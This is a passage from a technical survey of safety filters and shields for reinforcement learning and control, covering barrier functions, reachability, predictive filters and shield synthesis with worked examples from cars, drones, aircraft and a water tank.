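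The robot does not have to stop completely after a rejected action. A running robot that has slowed down under the recovery policy can speed up again as soon as the test allows. Bastani tried the method on the cart-pole, a standard problem in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. The learned policy drives the cart to the right as fast as it can, and the backup holds the pole in one place.

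The proof assumes that the simulator predicts exactly what will happen. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to systems with random disturbances. According to *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025), the robust version samples many possible futures and guarantees recovery only with some probability.

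A backup controller designed only for safety can sacrifice a lot of progress. For example, a car that comes up behind a parked lorry may brake to a halt when it could have moved into an empty lane. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps Bastani's test of whether the next state is recoverable but adds a planner that searches for the highest-reward route back to safety. The car may then change lanes, provided that it could still stop safely afterwards. The planner needs a description of the safe states to plan towards, so the method still requires a model.

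### The aviation standard

Aviation engineers call this family of methods run-time assurance. An aircraft maker normally must show before a flight that it developed each system to strict standards, which is difficult for a neural network or off-the-shelf software. ASTM standard F3269 offers an alternative, in which a trusted monitor and backup keep the unproven function within safe limits during the flight. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) dropped that restriction from its title and remains the active edition.

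The standard describes an architecture and good practice for setting the safe limits. It helps a maker present evidence to the aviation authority, but the maker must still show that its own monitor and backup work. LeClair and colleagues tested a collision avoidance system for small civil aircraft that used NASA software designed with F3269 in mind. Over 53 flights and 61.3 hours, the system caused few nuisance activations and avoided the ground in re-enactments of real accidents, but the tests also uncovered critical deficiencies in the software.

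### How much depends on the backup

A Simplex system can fail if its assumptions about the backup controller are wrong. The car that switches at 54.35 metres relies on braking at 5 m/s². If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the car could be travelling at 21 m/s and be 44.1 metres from the obstacle when the brakes come on. It would need 55 metres to stop and would hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s, even though the decision module had followed its rule exactly.

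The backup may also protect against only some failures. Turning off an insulin pump prevents an overdose but doesn't help a patient whose blood sugar is already too high. The switching condition in Phan and colleagues' artificial pancreas therefore covers only low blood sugar, and the network has to learn to avoid other failures during training.

Two backups can conflict. The Air Force has also developed a system that prevents mid-air collisions, and Air Force Magazine notes that pulling up to avoid the ground could put the aircraft in the path of another. The mid-air system therefore has nine manoeuvres to choose from, and engineers had to combine the two systems so that neither would cause the accident the other was meant to prevent.

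A weak backup makes the system overcautious, because the decision module has to intervene earlier, while the backup can still prevent a failure. In Bastani's extreme case, the backup consists only of the equilibrium policy, so every recoverable state is one in which the robot is at rest, and the shield never lets it move. A car that can brake but not steer around an obstacle has to slow down earlier than one that can do both. Pessimistic assumptions have the same effect. A car that treats the vehicle in front as if it might stop instantly would have to stay 54 metres behind it at 20 m/s, and other drivers would keep moving into that 2.7-second gap.

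A backup controller that can maneuver harder can intervene later. The F-16 can wait so long because it can pull up at 5 g, whereas the autopilots of civil aircraft generally stay below 2 g. NASA studies and experience with military aircraft had suggested that a system needs to pull up about as hard as a pilot would to keep nuisance activations rare. LeClair and colleagues report early flight tests indicating that much less force may be enough when the system can choose among several escape routes, since the aircraft can, for example, turn along a valley instead of climbing over the mountain at the end of it.

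*RECREG* (2026) tries to strengthen the backup by training it alongside the main policy. As the backup improves, it can recover from more states, so the shield restricts the main policy less. But the shield's estimate of which states are recoverable depends on a backup that is still learning, so the shield can let unsafe actions through early in training. Bastani's learned recovery policy avoids this problem by simulating every recovery to the end, which requires an accurate simulator.

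Some systems have no safe resting state. A jet cannot stop in the air, and Auto GCAS returns control after its manoeuvre to a pilot who may still be unconscious. A drone can hover only until its battery runs low, so its backup has to include a landing, and the recoverable region has to shrink as the charge falls. For such systems, the designer can either guarantee safety for a limited time or extend the backup until it reaches a state where the system can safely remain.

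## Adjusting continuous actions as little as possible (from 2014)

A backup controller replaces the proposed action entirely, even when a small correction would have been enough. When actions are continuous, such as speeds, forces or steering angles, a safety filter can make that small correction. Among all the safe actions, it executes the one closest to the proposed action. As an optimisation problem, this is

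minimise ‖u − uₚ‖² over all actions u that are safe in the present state,

where uₚ is the proposed action and ‖u − uₚ‖ is the distance between the two. If uₚ is safe, the solution is uₚ itself and the filter changes nothing.

The hard part is deciding which actions are safe, because there are infinitely many possible actions, the filter may have only milliseconds, and the test must account for what happens after the next step. A control barrier function provides a test that can be used as a constraint in the optimisation problem.

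### The barrier condition

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. Let h be a function of the state that is positive inside the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For a robot at position x facing a wall at 10 metres, h is the remaining distance, 10 − x. By Nagumo's theorem, the system stays in the region exactly when h never falls at the boundary (dh/dt ≥ 0 wherever h = 0).

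This rule says nothing about how to behave before the robot reaches the wall. An early kind of barrier function in effect applied dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere, which is safe but never lets the robot get any closer to the wall. The modern version, which Ames and others introduced in 2014 and later refined, is less strict:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The designer chooses the positive number α. Far from the boundary, where h is large, h may fall quickly, but it may fall only slowly close to the boundary. On the boundary, the condition becomes Nagumo's.

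Suppose the robot is at 9 metres, α is 1 per second and the policy asks for 3 m/s towards the wall.

1. The distance left is h = 10 − 9 = 1 metre.
2. Moving towards the wall at speed v reduces that distance at the same rate, so dh/dt = −v.
3. The condition −v ≥ −1 × 1 means that v can be at most 1 m/s.
4. The closest permitted speed to 3 m/s is 1 m/s, so the filter executes that.

At 9.5 metres the limit is 0.5 m/s. A robot that starts 1 metre from the wall and always moves at the limit is 37 cm away after one second, 14 cm after two and 5 cm after three, and it never touches the wall. The filter starts slowing a robot travelling at 3 m/s when it reaches 7 metres, where the limit drops to that speed. With α = 3, the filter would start slowing it at 9 metres.

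The condition also helps if something pushes the robot out of the safe region. If the limit is a painted line and the robot slides 0.2 metres past it, h is −0.2 and the filter makes the robot move back towards the line at 0.2 m/s or more. Ames and colleagues consider this useful because noise and modelling errors can push a real system over the boundary.

For many robots and vehicles, dh/dt = a + b·u, where a is the rate at which h would change without any control and b gives the effect of each component of the action. The condition is then linear in u, and the optimisation is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. With a single condition and no limits on the motors, there is even a formula. If uₚ violates the condition, the filter executes

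u = uₚ + b(−αh − a − b·uₚ)/‖b‖².

For the robot at 9 metres, a = 0 and b = −1, so u = 3 − 2 = 1. If the policy had also output a velocity of 2 m/s along the wall, the filter would not change that component, and the robot would move along the wall while approaching it at 1 m/s.

The proof assumes that the filter acts continuously, but a computer updates its commands at intervals. Hsu and colleagues show that α must then be less than one divided by the interval. With α = 20 and ten updates a second, the filter lets a robot 0.2 metres from the wall move at up to 4 m/s. It therefore allows the policy's 3 m/s, and the robot hits the wall before the next update. Old measurements cause a similar problem, and *Physical AI* lists fresh state estimates among a filter's requirements. If the position reading is half a second old, a robot moving at 3 m/s may be 1.5 metres from the wall while the filter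 uses a distance of 3 metres, and so allows twice the speed it should.

### Limited brakes and conflicting conditions

Unlike the robot in the example, a car cannot change its speed instantly. With h as the distance to an obstacle and α = 1, the filter would let a car travel at 20 m/s until it was 20 metres away. To obey the condition after that, the car would have to slow down at 20 m/s², four times what its brakes can do. Setting α to 0.25 keeps the required braking within the car's limit, but the car then starts slowing at 80 metres, twice its stopping distance.

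A better solution is to include the speed in h. Ames and colleagues describe choosing an evasive manoeuvre, such as full braking, and defining h as the smallest margin that would be reached if the manoeuvre began now. For the car this is h = d − v²/10, the distance that would remain after stopping. With α = 1, a car travelling at 20 m/s may hold its speed at 60 metres, must brake at 2.5 m/s² at 50 metres, and must brake at the full 5 m/s² at 40 metres. The filter never requires more braking than the car can deliver, and it slows the car gradually, whereas a Simplex system would wait and then brake fully.

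Engineers call this a backup control barrier function because it builds a backup controller into h. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) compare the states in which this method, Bastani's shield and a third method, gatekeeper, each leave the policy's actions unchanged. They prove that Bastani's shield is a special case of gatekeeper. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) gives a formula for the backup barrier function's correction, so the filter does not have to search for it numerically.

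Two conditions can also conflict even when each is reasonable alone. Suppose a wall is 1 metre ahead of the robot, and a trolley 1 metre behind it is approaching at 2 m/s. With α = 1, the wall condition limits the robot to at most 1 m/s and the trolley condition requires at least 1 m/s, so the robot can only drive at exactly 1 m/s. Once both gaps have shrunk to half a metre, the limits are at most 0.5 m/s and at least 1.5 m/s. No speed satisfies both, so the optimisation has no solution and the filter has no action to execute.

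Bajelani and van Heusden (2024) call this risk a notable challenge for barrier functions when actions are limited. The designer can look for a single h that covers both hazards, which would have made the robot step aside earlier. Otherwise the filter needs a rule for what to do when there is no solution. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests either a predefined action, such as braking or landing, or the least dangerous action available.

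### Computing the safe region as a game

The designer of a barrier function has to find a suitable h, whereas Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes one from a model of the system. It builds on the theory of pursuit games that Rufus Isaacs developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 1960s. One player, the controller, steers the system away from failure. The other, the disturbance, represents wind, worn parts or another vehicle and steers the system towards failure. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains that the disturbance can choose its move after the controller's. Real wind does not react to a drone's commands, but some gust will happen to be the worst one for the command chosen.

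The calculation gives each state x a value V(x), which is the closest the system will come to failure if both players do their best. It starts from g(x), the present distance to failure, and works backwards in time with the rule

V(x) = min{g(x), max over u of min over d of V(next state)},

where u is the controller's action and d the disturbance. Each pass uses the values from the previous pass for the next state, and the calculation stops when the values no longer change. The safe region consists of all states with V ≥ 0. If a car's brakes deliver between 4 and 5 m/s² depending on the road, the disturbance always picks 4, and the result is V = d − v²/8.

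The simplest filter of this kind lets the policy take any action that keeps V at or above zero in the next state. If the policy's action would not, the filter instead executes the action with the best worst-case value.

Computing V becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. The usual method uses a grid, and with 100 grid points for each variable, the car's two variables need 10,000 points and six variables need a trillion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables, but a basic model of a drone has twelve (position, orientation and the rates at which they change). Splitting a system into loosely connected parts can help. Bansal and colleagues report calculations for quadrotor models with six and ten variables.

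### Planning a way out at every step

A predictive safety filter plans at each step instead of computing a safe region in advance. The version in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) searches for a short sequence of actions that respects every limit and ends in a small set of states where a simple controller can keep the system safe. Among such sequences, it chooses the one whose first action is closest to the policy's proposal. The system executes that first action, and the filter plans again.

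When the filter finds no new plan, it searches for a shorter one with the same kind of ending. If the model is accurate, such a plan must exist, because the rest of the previous plan is one. Bastani's shield tests a single fixed backup, but this filter can search for any safe plan. It may let a car approach an obstacle too fast to stop in time, provided the car can still steer around it.

The plan has to be long enough to reach the final set. A car that can only brake needs four seconds to stop from 20 m/s, so a filter that plans three seconds ahead and requires a standstill at the end would limit the car to 15 m/s. A longer plan allows more speed but takes more computation.

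Small errors in the model can make even the previous plan unusable. Wabersich and Zeilinger's later *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) therefore adds a second optimisation problem, which always has a solution because it penalises violations of the limits rather than forbidding them. Its solutions steer the system back to states where the original filter can find a plan.

| Method | What the designer supplies | Work at each step | As the number of variables grows |
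|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | A function h for which a safe action always exists | A small quadratic program | The program stays cheap, but h becomes harder to find |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | A model and limits on the disturbance | Looking up a stored value | The advance calculation grows exponentially |
| Predictive safety filter | A model and a small set of safe final states | Planning several steps ahead | No grid, but planning may become too slow |

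Engineers often avoid the problem of many variables by designing the filter for a simpler model of the system. *Safety-critical control for autonomous systems* (2024) brings together methods for building barrier functions for flying, legged and wheeled robots from barrier functions for much simpler models. For example, the filter might treat a walking robot as a point moving across the floor, while another controller moves the legs.

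### Filters around learning agents

In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) learned the filter's model from data. Before training the agent, they ran 1,000 episodes of random actions in each task. They used this data to train a small neural network to estimate how strongly each component of an action would change a safety signal, such as the distance to a wall, by the next step. A "safety layer" at the end of the policy then corrects each action using nearly the same formula as for the robot and the wall, with the network's outputs in place of b. The formula assumes that at most one limit matters at a time.

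The researchers tested the layer in four simulated tasks. In two, the agent moved a ball towards a changing target along a line or inside a cube, and in the other two it steered a spaceship between walls. With the layer, no test episode during training ended in a violation in any of the ten repetitions of each task. Penalising the agent for coming close to the walls left many violations at all six margins tested. In the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the safety layer learned to reach the target, because the others kept crashing and starting again.

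The zero violations depend partly on safety margins that the researchers set by hand. The layer started correcting the ball 0.1 from the edge of a box one unit wide, and the spaceship 0.05 from walls one unit apart. These margins left room for inertia, which a one-step prediction can miss. When each episode of training data repeated a single random action, the network's predictions improved but the safety layer did worse, because the data covered fewer situations. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* extends the layer to several agents and adds a way to proceed when no correction satisfies every limit.

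Action projection means moving an unsafe action to the nearest safe one, as the safety layer does. A stricter filter computes a set that contains every state the robot could reach, allowing for noise and measurement errors. It can represent this set as a polynomial zonotope, a flexible geometric shape that lets it calculate how the set depends on the action. It then finds the action closest to the proposed one that keeps the whole set clear of obstacles. This optimisation is harder to solve than the safety layer's formula, but the result accounts for all the disturbances in the model.

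Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, put a Hamilton–Jacobi filter on a real quadrotor. The safety model had only two variables, altitude and vertical speed, and the drone had to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres. In the first experiment, the learning controller began in mid-air with all its parameters at zero, so the drone went into free fall. When the drone reached the boundary of the safe region, the filter commanded full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. The drone never crashed, and the controller learned to climb after about 40 seconds and to roughly follow a path alternating between 1.5 and 0.1 metres after 60.

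In the second experiment, the filter also learned from flight data. It first assumed, cautiously, that unknown forces could change the drone's acceleration by up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction. It then estimated those forces with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also gives the uncertainty of its estimates, and recomputed the safe region. The first estimate used ten seconds of data and made the region too large. The drone soon measured forces close to the edge of the estimated range, so the filter kept it away from the ground. A new estimate from 20 seconds of data gave a region larger than the original one, and the drone resumed its path.

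The third experiment tested this check on the model. After about 45 seconds of flight, the researchers switched on a fan that the model did not include. The drone stayed out of the disturbed air near the floor when it used the check, but without the check it hit the ground repeatedly, even though it had a filter with a proof of safety. The check guarantees safety only locally, for a short time and with a chosen probability.

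### Stuck at the boundary

A policy can learn more slowly if it keeps choosing actions that its filter overrides. With the falling drone, control switched rapidly between the policy and the filter for several seconds near the floor, and the drone's movements under the filter's commands gave little information about the effects of the policy's own commands.

A smoother filter can still leave the robot stuck. Suppose a policy always heads straight for a target behind a wall, and there is a door five metres to one side. The filter removes the part of the motion that would cause a collision, so the robot slides along the wall until it is opposite the target. There, the closest safe action to "straight ahead" is to stand still. Moving towards the door would also be safe, but it is further from what the policy proposed, so the filter keeps the robot safe but the robot never reaches the target.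 To get out of this deadlock, the robot needs a planner or a policy that takes the wall into account.

*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) tested gradual correction with human drivers in a racing simulator. Its filter learned a safety value from experience and limited how fast that value could fall, as a barrier function does. Drivers were significantly safer with the filter than without assistance. Compared with a filter that intervened only at the safety boundary, it left them significantly more in control and made smoother corrections. Drivers also reported more satisfaction, according to Princeton University's account of the study. The results show that people accept gradual corrections better, but a learning policy might react differently.

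*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), co-written by Ames, describes also putting barrier functions on the VISTA F-16, a fighter converted for testing new flight software. Auto GCAS, by contrast, does not intervene until the last moment and then takes over completely.

### The common principle

Hsu and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, all provably safe filters work because each has a fallback policy, though sometimes only implicitly. In a Hamilton–Jacobi filter, the fallback is the action with the best worst-case value. In a barrier filter, it is the action that raises h fastest, and in a predictive filter, it is the rest of the last plan.

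1. The monitor passes an action only if the system has not already failed and the fallback could keep it safe from every state the action might lead to.
2. Whenever the fallback's own action would pass, the filter executes an action that passes.

If the fallback passes at the start, the system stays safe forever, by the same step-by-step argument as in Bastani's proof. This holds even if the filter never uses the fallback, as long as the fallback remains available.

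As with Simplex, the guarantee holds for every policy, including one that is still learning. Hsu and colleagues also show that a policy trained behind a perfect filter, without any regard for safety, can do as well as the best safe policy, because the filter blocks only actions that no safe policy could take.

The strength of each filter's guarantee depends on how well the filter meets the first condition. A Hamilton–Jacobi filter meets it for every disturbance within the assumed limits, apart from numerical error. Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter for uncertain models meets it with a probability the designer chooses. A barrier filter meets it only if h is valid for the real system, including its actuator limits. Dalal and colleagues' safety layer does not meet it, because it checks only that the next state is within the limits, not that the agent could stay within them afterwards. A spaceship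 moving too fast could pass the check at one step and be unable to avoid the wall at the next. Filters with learned safety values, like the one in the racing study, can work well on complicated systems, but Hsu and colleagues stress that these values alone carry no guarantee.

A designer can use learning without losing the guarantee by learning only the fallback, as Bastani's shield allows. Hsu and colleagues describe training the fallback against a simulated opponent that chooses the disturbances, then checking at each step that the fallback would still work under every disturbance in the model. A fallback trained this way has kept a four-legged robot from falling when a person kicked it. The check makes the filter more cautious, since it has to allow for disturbances that may never occur.

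## Shields computed in advance from a model (from 2015)

Barrier functions suit limits on distance or speed, but many safety rules concern the order and timing of events. For example, a traffic light must show red to both roads before switching the green from one to the other. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) described how to build a shield for such rules automatically. In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea to learning agents.

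### A few rules for a complicated circuit

Bloem and colleagues developed shields for hardware. Engineers can try to prove that a chip design obeys its rules in every situation, but the proof may be too large for any computer, and a manufacturer may not have the source code of a component it bought. Engineers can also have a computer generate the whole design from a complete specification, but that can be as hard to write as the design itself. A shield needs a specification of only the few critical rules. It sits at the design's output, passes legal outputs unchanged and corrects the others. Because it does not depend on how the design works inside, the same shield fits any design with the same inputs and outputs. It must correct an illegal output immediately, because a clocked circuit cannot halt or wait.

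The main example is a crossing between a highway and a farm road. The controller may be complicated, with car sensors, timers and links to other traffic lights, but the critical rules are short:

1. The two roads never have green at the same time.
2. Both roads have red when an emergency vehicle approaches.
3. The green never passes from one road to the other without a moment of red for both.

The first two rules depend only on the current output, and a shield for them needs just three logic gates. The third depends on what happened before, so the shield must track which road, if either, has a green light.

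After a correction, it can be unclear which state the shield should continue from. Suppose the farm road has a green light and the controller turns both lights green. A correct controller might have left the farm road green or turned both lights red. The shield tracks both possibilities until a later output rules one out.

When several corrections are legal, the choice between them affects how long the shield must keep intervening. Bloem and colleagues planted a bug that made a controller switch the green directly from the farm road to the highway. The shield showed red to both roads for one step, which made the controller's next output, green for the highway, legal. Leaving the farm road green would also have been legal, but the shield would then have had to correct the next output as well. A shield is k-stabilising if it deviates from the design for at most k steps in a row after a violation,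 and this one had k = 1. If the design makes a second mistake during those steps, the shield still enforces the rules but no longer limits its corrections. In the journal version of this work, Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues also describe the aim as returning control as soon as possible.

A component that gets no signal when its output is corrected can behave oddly afterwards. In another test, a circuit that allocates access to a data bus miscounted and started a transfer too early. The shield blocked the transfer, but the circuit acted as if the transfer were under way and did not start another until the blocked one would have finished. A learning agent can do better if it receives the executed action along with the reward.

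### From written rules to a game

The shields of 2015 relied on mistakes being rare. An agent that explores makes them constantly, and whether an action is a mistake often depends on what the environment does next. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore added a model of the environment and computed the shield from it before training. Their example is a 100-litre hot-water tank whose valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds.

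The designer first writes the rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The operator G means "always" and X means "at the next step", which for the tank is one second later. The rules for the water level are G(level > 0) and G(level < 100). The rule for closing the valve is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

If the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that. The same rule applies with "open" and "closed" swapped.

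A standard algorithm then translates the rules into an automaton, a machine with a small number of states that reads events one at a time and moves to an error state as soon as an event breaks a rule. The tank's automaton has six other states, which record whether the valve is open or closed and for how long it has been so (one second, two, or three or more).

Computing the shield also requires a coarse model of the environment. The tank's model has 100 states, one for each litre. While the valve is open, the level stays the same or rises by up to 2 litres a second, and while it is closed, the level stays the same or falls by up to 1 litre a second. The model has no probabilities and leaves out how much energy the heater uses at each level, which the agent has to learn. The model must include everything the real tank can do, and may include behaviour that the tank never shows.

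Finally, the designer combines the automaton and the model into a game. Each state pairs a valve history with a water level, which makes 6 × 100 = 600 states. Two more states, for a total of 602, cover the remaining cases. The game enters one when a rule is broken. It enters the other, which Alshiekh and colleagues call the paradise state, when the tank does something the model excludes.

In the game, the agent sets the valve and the environment chooses how the level changes. The agent wins if it never breaks a rule. It also wins if the game reaches the paradise state, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model.

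### Working backwards from failure

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes how to find the safe region by working backwards through the game. The computer first marks every failed state as dangerous. In each round, it also marks every state in which the environment can move the game to a dangerous state whatever the agent does. When a round adds nothing new, the unmarked states are the safe region. The time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the game. Ramadge and Wonham's calculation for the factory uses the same logic, and Hamilton–Jacobi reachability applies it to continuous systems.

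With levels in whole litres, the tank calculation is short enough to do by hand. A level below 1 or above 99 counts as a failure.

| Round | Dangerous because the tank may run dry | Dangerous because it may overflow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 litre, valve closed for one or two seconds | 98 or 99 litres, valve open for one or two seconds |
| 2 | 2 litres, valve closed for one second | 96 or 97 litres, valve open for one second |
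| 3 | Nothing new | Nothing new |

A valve that has been closed for one second has to stay closed for two more, so a tank with 2 litres could be empty before the valve can reopen. The third round adds no more dangerous states because the agent can still choose a safe action in every earlier state. For example, when the tank holds 94 litres and the valve has been closed long enough to open again, opening it could lead within a second to a dangerous state, with 96 litres in the tank and a valve that has to stay open. But the agent can leave the valve closed, so the 94-litre state is safe, and the shield only has to forbid opening the valve there.

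The finished shield allows an action if every level that could follow keeps the game in the safe region. For the tank, this gives the two limits already mentioned, no opening above 93 litres and no closing below 4. The shield also forces the valve open at 1 litre and shut at 98. The computer derived all four numbers from the capacity, the flow rates and the three-second limit in less than a second.

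### Two proofs and one assumption

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield built this way is correct, meaning that the agent never breaks a rule and always has at least one action available. The proof goes step by step, like Bastani's. From every state in the safe region, the shield allows at least one action, and every action it allows leads to another state in the region. The agent therefore never breaks a rule unless the environment has first departed from the model. As with Simplex, this holds while the agent is still learning. The proof doesn't cover whether the agent will still find the best policy, which depends partly on how it is rewarded when the shield replaces its action.

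Alshiekh and colleagues also prove minimal interference, which means that the shield forbids an action only when safety requires it. If the shield forbids an action, the environment can force a rule violation once the action is taken, within a finite number of moves that the model allows, whatever the agent does. They construct a second environment that fits the model and everything observed so far, and in which every move the model allows has some chance of happening. In that environment, the action would carry a risk that no later action could remove. Nothing the shield has observed distinguishes this environment from the actual one, so any shield that guarantees safety wherever the model holds must forbid the action too.

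Both proofs assume that the model includes everything the environment can do. If a faulty pipe lets in 3 litres a second, a valve that opens at 93 litres can add 9 litres before it is allowed to close, and the tank overflows even though the shield has worked as designed. An overly cautious model can make the shield block safe actions. If the inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres a second, opening the valve at 94 litres could raise the level to 98.5 at most, but the shield still forbids it. The shield still counts as minimally interfering, because the proof compares it only with shields that are safe in every environment the model allows.

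Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, use a mine pump to show how a shield can fail when one of its assumptions is false. The pump must run when the water is high and must stop when there is methane, because running it then could set off an explosion. The model assumes that high water and methane never occur together. While that holds, the shield gives the agent more freedom than a fixed controller that pumps only at high water, since the agent may also pump at other times, such as when electricity is cheap. If high water and methane occur together, no action satisfies both rules and the shield's behaviour is undefined.

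Alshiekh and colleagues see the need for a model as the method's main drawback, but argue that it is unavoidable. If the safe actions depend on the state of the environment, a shield needs some information about which actions are dangerous in each state.

### What the first experiments found

Alshiekh and colleagues tested the method on several small simulated tasks. Computing each shield took a few seconds at most. The last row of the table comes from the version of the paper published in 2018, which replaces Seaquest, an Atari submarine game, with a Pac-Man game.

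| Task | What the shield prevents | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Robot visiting regions of a 9 × 9 grid in order | Hitting walls, or staying on a bomb for more than two steps | Tended to be faster |
| Robot in a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | Hitting walls or the opponent | Better final path with one version of the shield |
| Car driving around a block | Hitting walls | Faster |
| Water tank | Running dry, overflowing, switching the valve too soon | Same final policy, reached much sooner |
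| Seaquest | Running out of oxygen, or surfacing without divers while oxygen remains | None |
| Pac-Man in an 18 × 5 maze | Meeting the ghost | Cleared the maze from the first game |

The shielded agents never crashed in the grids or on the road, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the 9 × 9 grid, an unshielded agent with a large penalty for unsafe actions never earned as much reward as the shielded agent, or even as much as an unshielded agent with an ordinary penalty.

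Part of the gain in speed may come from extra updates rather than from avoiding danger. When the shield rejects an action, the agent can update its estimates for both the rejected action and the executed one. An agent that submits a ranking of three actions can update up to four estimates at once. In the 15 × 9 grid, the only agent to find the best path submitted such rankings and received no penalty for rejected actions.

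In Seaquest, the shield enforced its two rules but did not change the agent's performance. This may be because the rules left most of the game's difficulty in place, since the submarine also has to avoid or destroy objects. In Pac-Man, the ghost is the only danger, and the shield removes that danger entirely. The choice of game affects the overall conclusion. The longer 2017 paper, which includes Seaquest, reports that shielding improved learning in most cases, while the 2018 version reports an improvement in all cases.

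The tests also favoured shields because the model of the grid worlds matched them exactly. A designer can arrange such a match in a simulation but rarely in a real system.

### A drone that tries to collide

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) demonstrates shielding with an agent that flies a drone across a grid to deliver a package without hitting buildings or a second drone. In the model, the second drone is an opponent trying to collide, so the guarantee holds however that drone behaves. The agent trains with a pre-shield and receives a reward for delivering the package, a penalty for each collision and a small penalty for every step.

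Over five runs, the shielded agent never collided, and on average it learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. The hard part of the task was avoiding the second drone, which the shielded agent did not have to learn. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and reached a similar final reward.

A worst-case model ignores how likely each event is. It gives a drone that steers into another the same weight as one that keeps to its course, so the shield may forbid routes that are almost always harmless. If one drone could always force a collision with the other, the safe region would be empty and no shield could give an absolute guarantee. The designer would have to relax the requirement, for example by accepting a small probability of collision, as many shields have done since 2018.

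### From preventing failure to reaching a goal

A shield that enforces only safety would let a delivery drone stay on the ground forever. Setting a deadline for the goal turns it into a safety property that a shield can enforce. Bloem and colleagues did this for several common kinds of rule, but the automaton then has to count the steps to the deadline. For one rule with a deadline of 256 steps, the automaton needed 259 states and the shield took 34 seconds to compute. For another, the computing time rose from 5 seconds with a deadline of 12 steps to 377 seconds with a deadline of 16.

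A shield can also keep the goal reachable without forcing the agent to pursue it. For example, it can forbid any detour that would leave the drone with too little charge to reach its destination. If the agent also explores at random, so that it tries every allowed action at some point, it will eventually get there. The shield of Georgescu and colleagues preserves liveness in this sense, because the agent can still achieve its goals from every state it visits.

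Anand and colleagues go further and enforce the goal itself for already trained policies. Their shield gradually changes the policy's action probabilities instead of stepping in at one chosen moment, which might be too early.

Consider a factory robot that must keep returning to a charging station. The shield first solves a game, as before, and uses the solution to label some of the actions in each state. It then adjusts the policy's probabilities with a setting γ, which controls how strongly it intervenes:

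- An unsafe action gets probability zero.
- Some actions are harmless a few times but would prevent the robot from reaching its goal if it kept taking them. Such an action loses γ for each time the robot has taken it.
- A progress action, such as the turn towards the charging station, gains γ for each time the robot has passed the turning without taking it. Once the robot takes the turn, the count starts again from zero.

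The shield rescales the results so that they add up to one. It then sets any probability at or below a small threshold to zero and rescales again.

Suppose that at one junction the policy turns towards the station with probability 0.1 and continues working with probability 0.9, and that γ is 0.1. After n passes without a turn, the probability of turning is (0.1 + 0.1n)/(1 + 0.1n), which is 0.18 after one pass and 0.55 after ten. The robot has about a 1% chance of missing the turn ten times in a row. If it kept missing the turn, a threshold of 0.05 would force it to turn after 170 passes, when the probability of continuing would have fallen to 0.9/18 = 0.05. With γ = 1, this would happen after 17 passes. An operator can change γ while the robot is running, for example by raising it when the battery is low.

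Anand and colleagues prove that, from anywhere in the safe region, the shielded policy always meets its goals, or meets them with probability one if the game treats chance events as random instead of adversarial. They also prove a form of minimal interference. If the robot could still meet its goals after a given finite sequence of events, then with small enough settings the shield lowers the probability of that sequence by as little as the designer likes. In practice there is a trade-off between the two guarantees, because a shield that barely changes the policy may take a very long time to bring the robot to its goal.

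The experiments measured this trade-off on 383 randomly generated grids. Each robot had learned to collect as much reward as possible, and the shield also had to make it keep visiting a target region. The shielded robots were compared with a policy with added random moves, which also reaches the target eventually, but only by chance. Over 100,000 steps, the shielded robots visited the target far more often for a similar reward. Raising γ increased the visits but lowered the reward, and the reward fell more steeply when the target was far from the places that gave rewards.

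Anand and colleagues also applied the shield to a simulated lunar lander that had learned to touch down safely but not necessarily on the landing pad. The shield added the requirement to land on the pad, which a safety shield could not have done. The policies in these tests were fixed, so the results do not show how an agent would learn with such a shield. The researchers also did not compare it with earlier shields of this kind, because the software for those was unavailable.

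### How large a model can be

The backward calculation is fast for the number of states it covers, but that number multiplies with every feature added to the model. Suppose two drones fly over a grid of 400 cells. Their positions alone give 400 × 400 = 160,000 states. Adding ten battery levels, ten temperatures and 400 possible destinations brings the total to 6.4 billion.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that shields can handle environments with billions of states by leaving out every feature that is irrelevant to safety. Leaving out temperature and the destination, for example, shrinks the model of the two drones to 1.6 million states. Only the shield ignores these features, so the agent can still use them to decide where to fly. The designer has to choose carefully which features to leave out, because if cold weather drains the battery, a model without temperature could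 overestimate how far the drone can fly.

Alshiekh and colleagues simplified their models in the same way. The driving agent received the car's position and heading, but the shield needed only data on which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. In Seaquest, the agent learned from images of the screen, while the shield used only the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of divers on board. It read these directly from the game's software. A shield for a real submarine would have to get this information from sensors.

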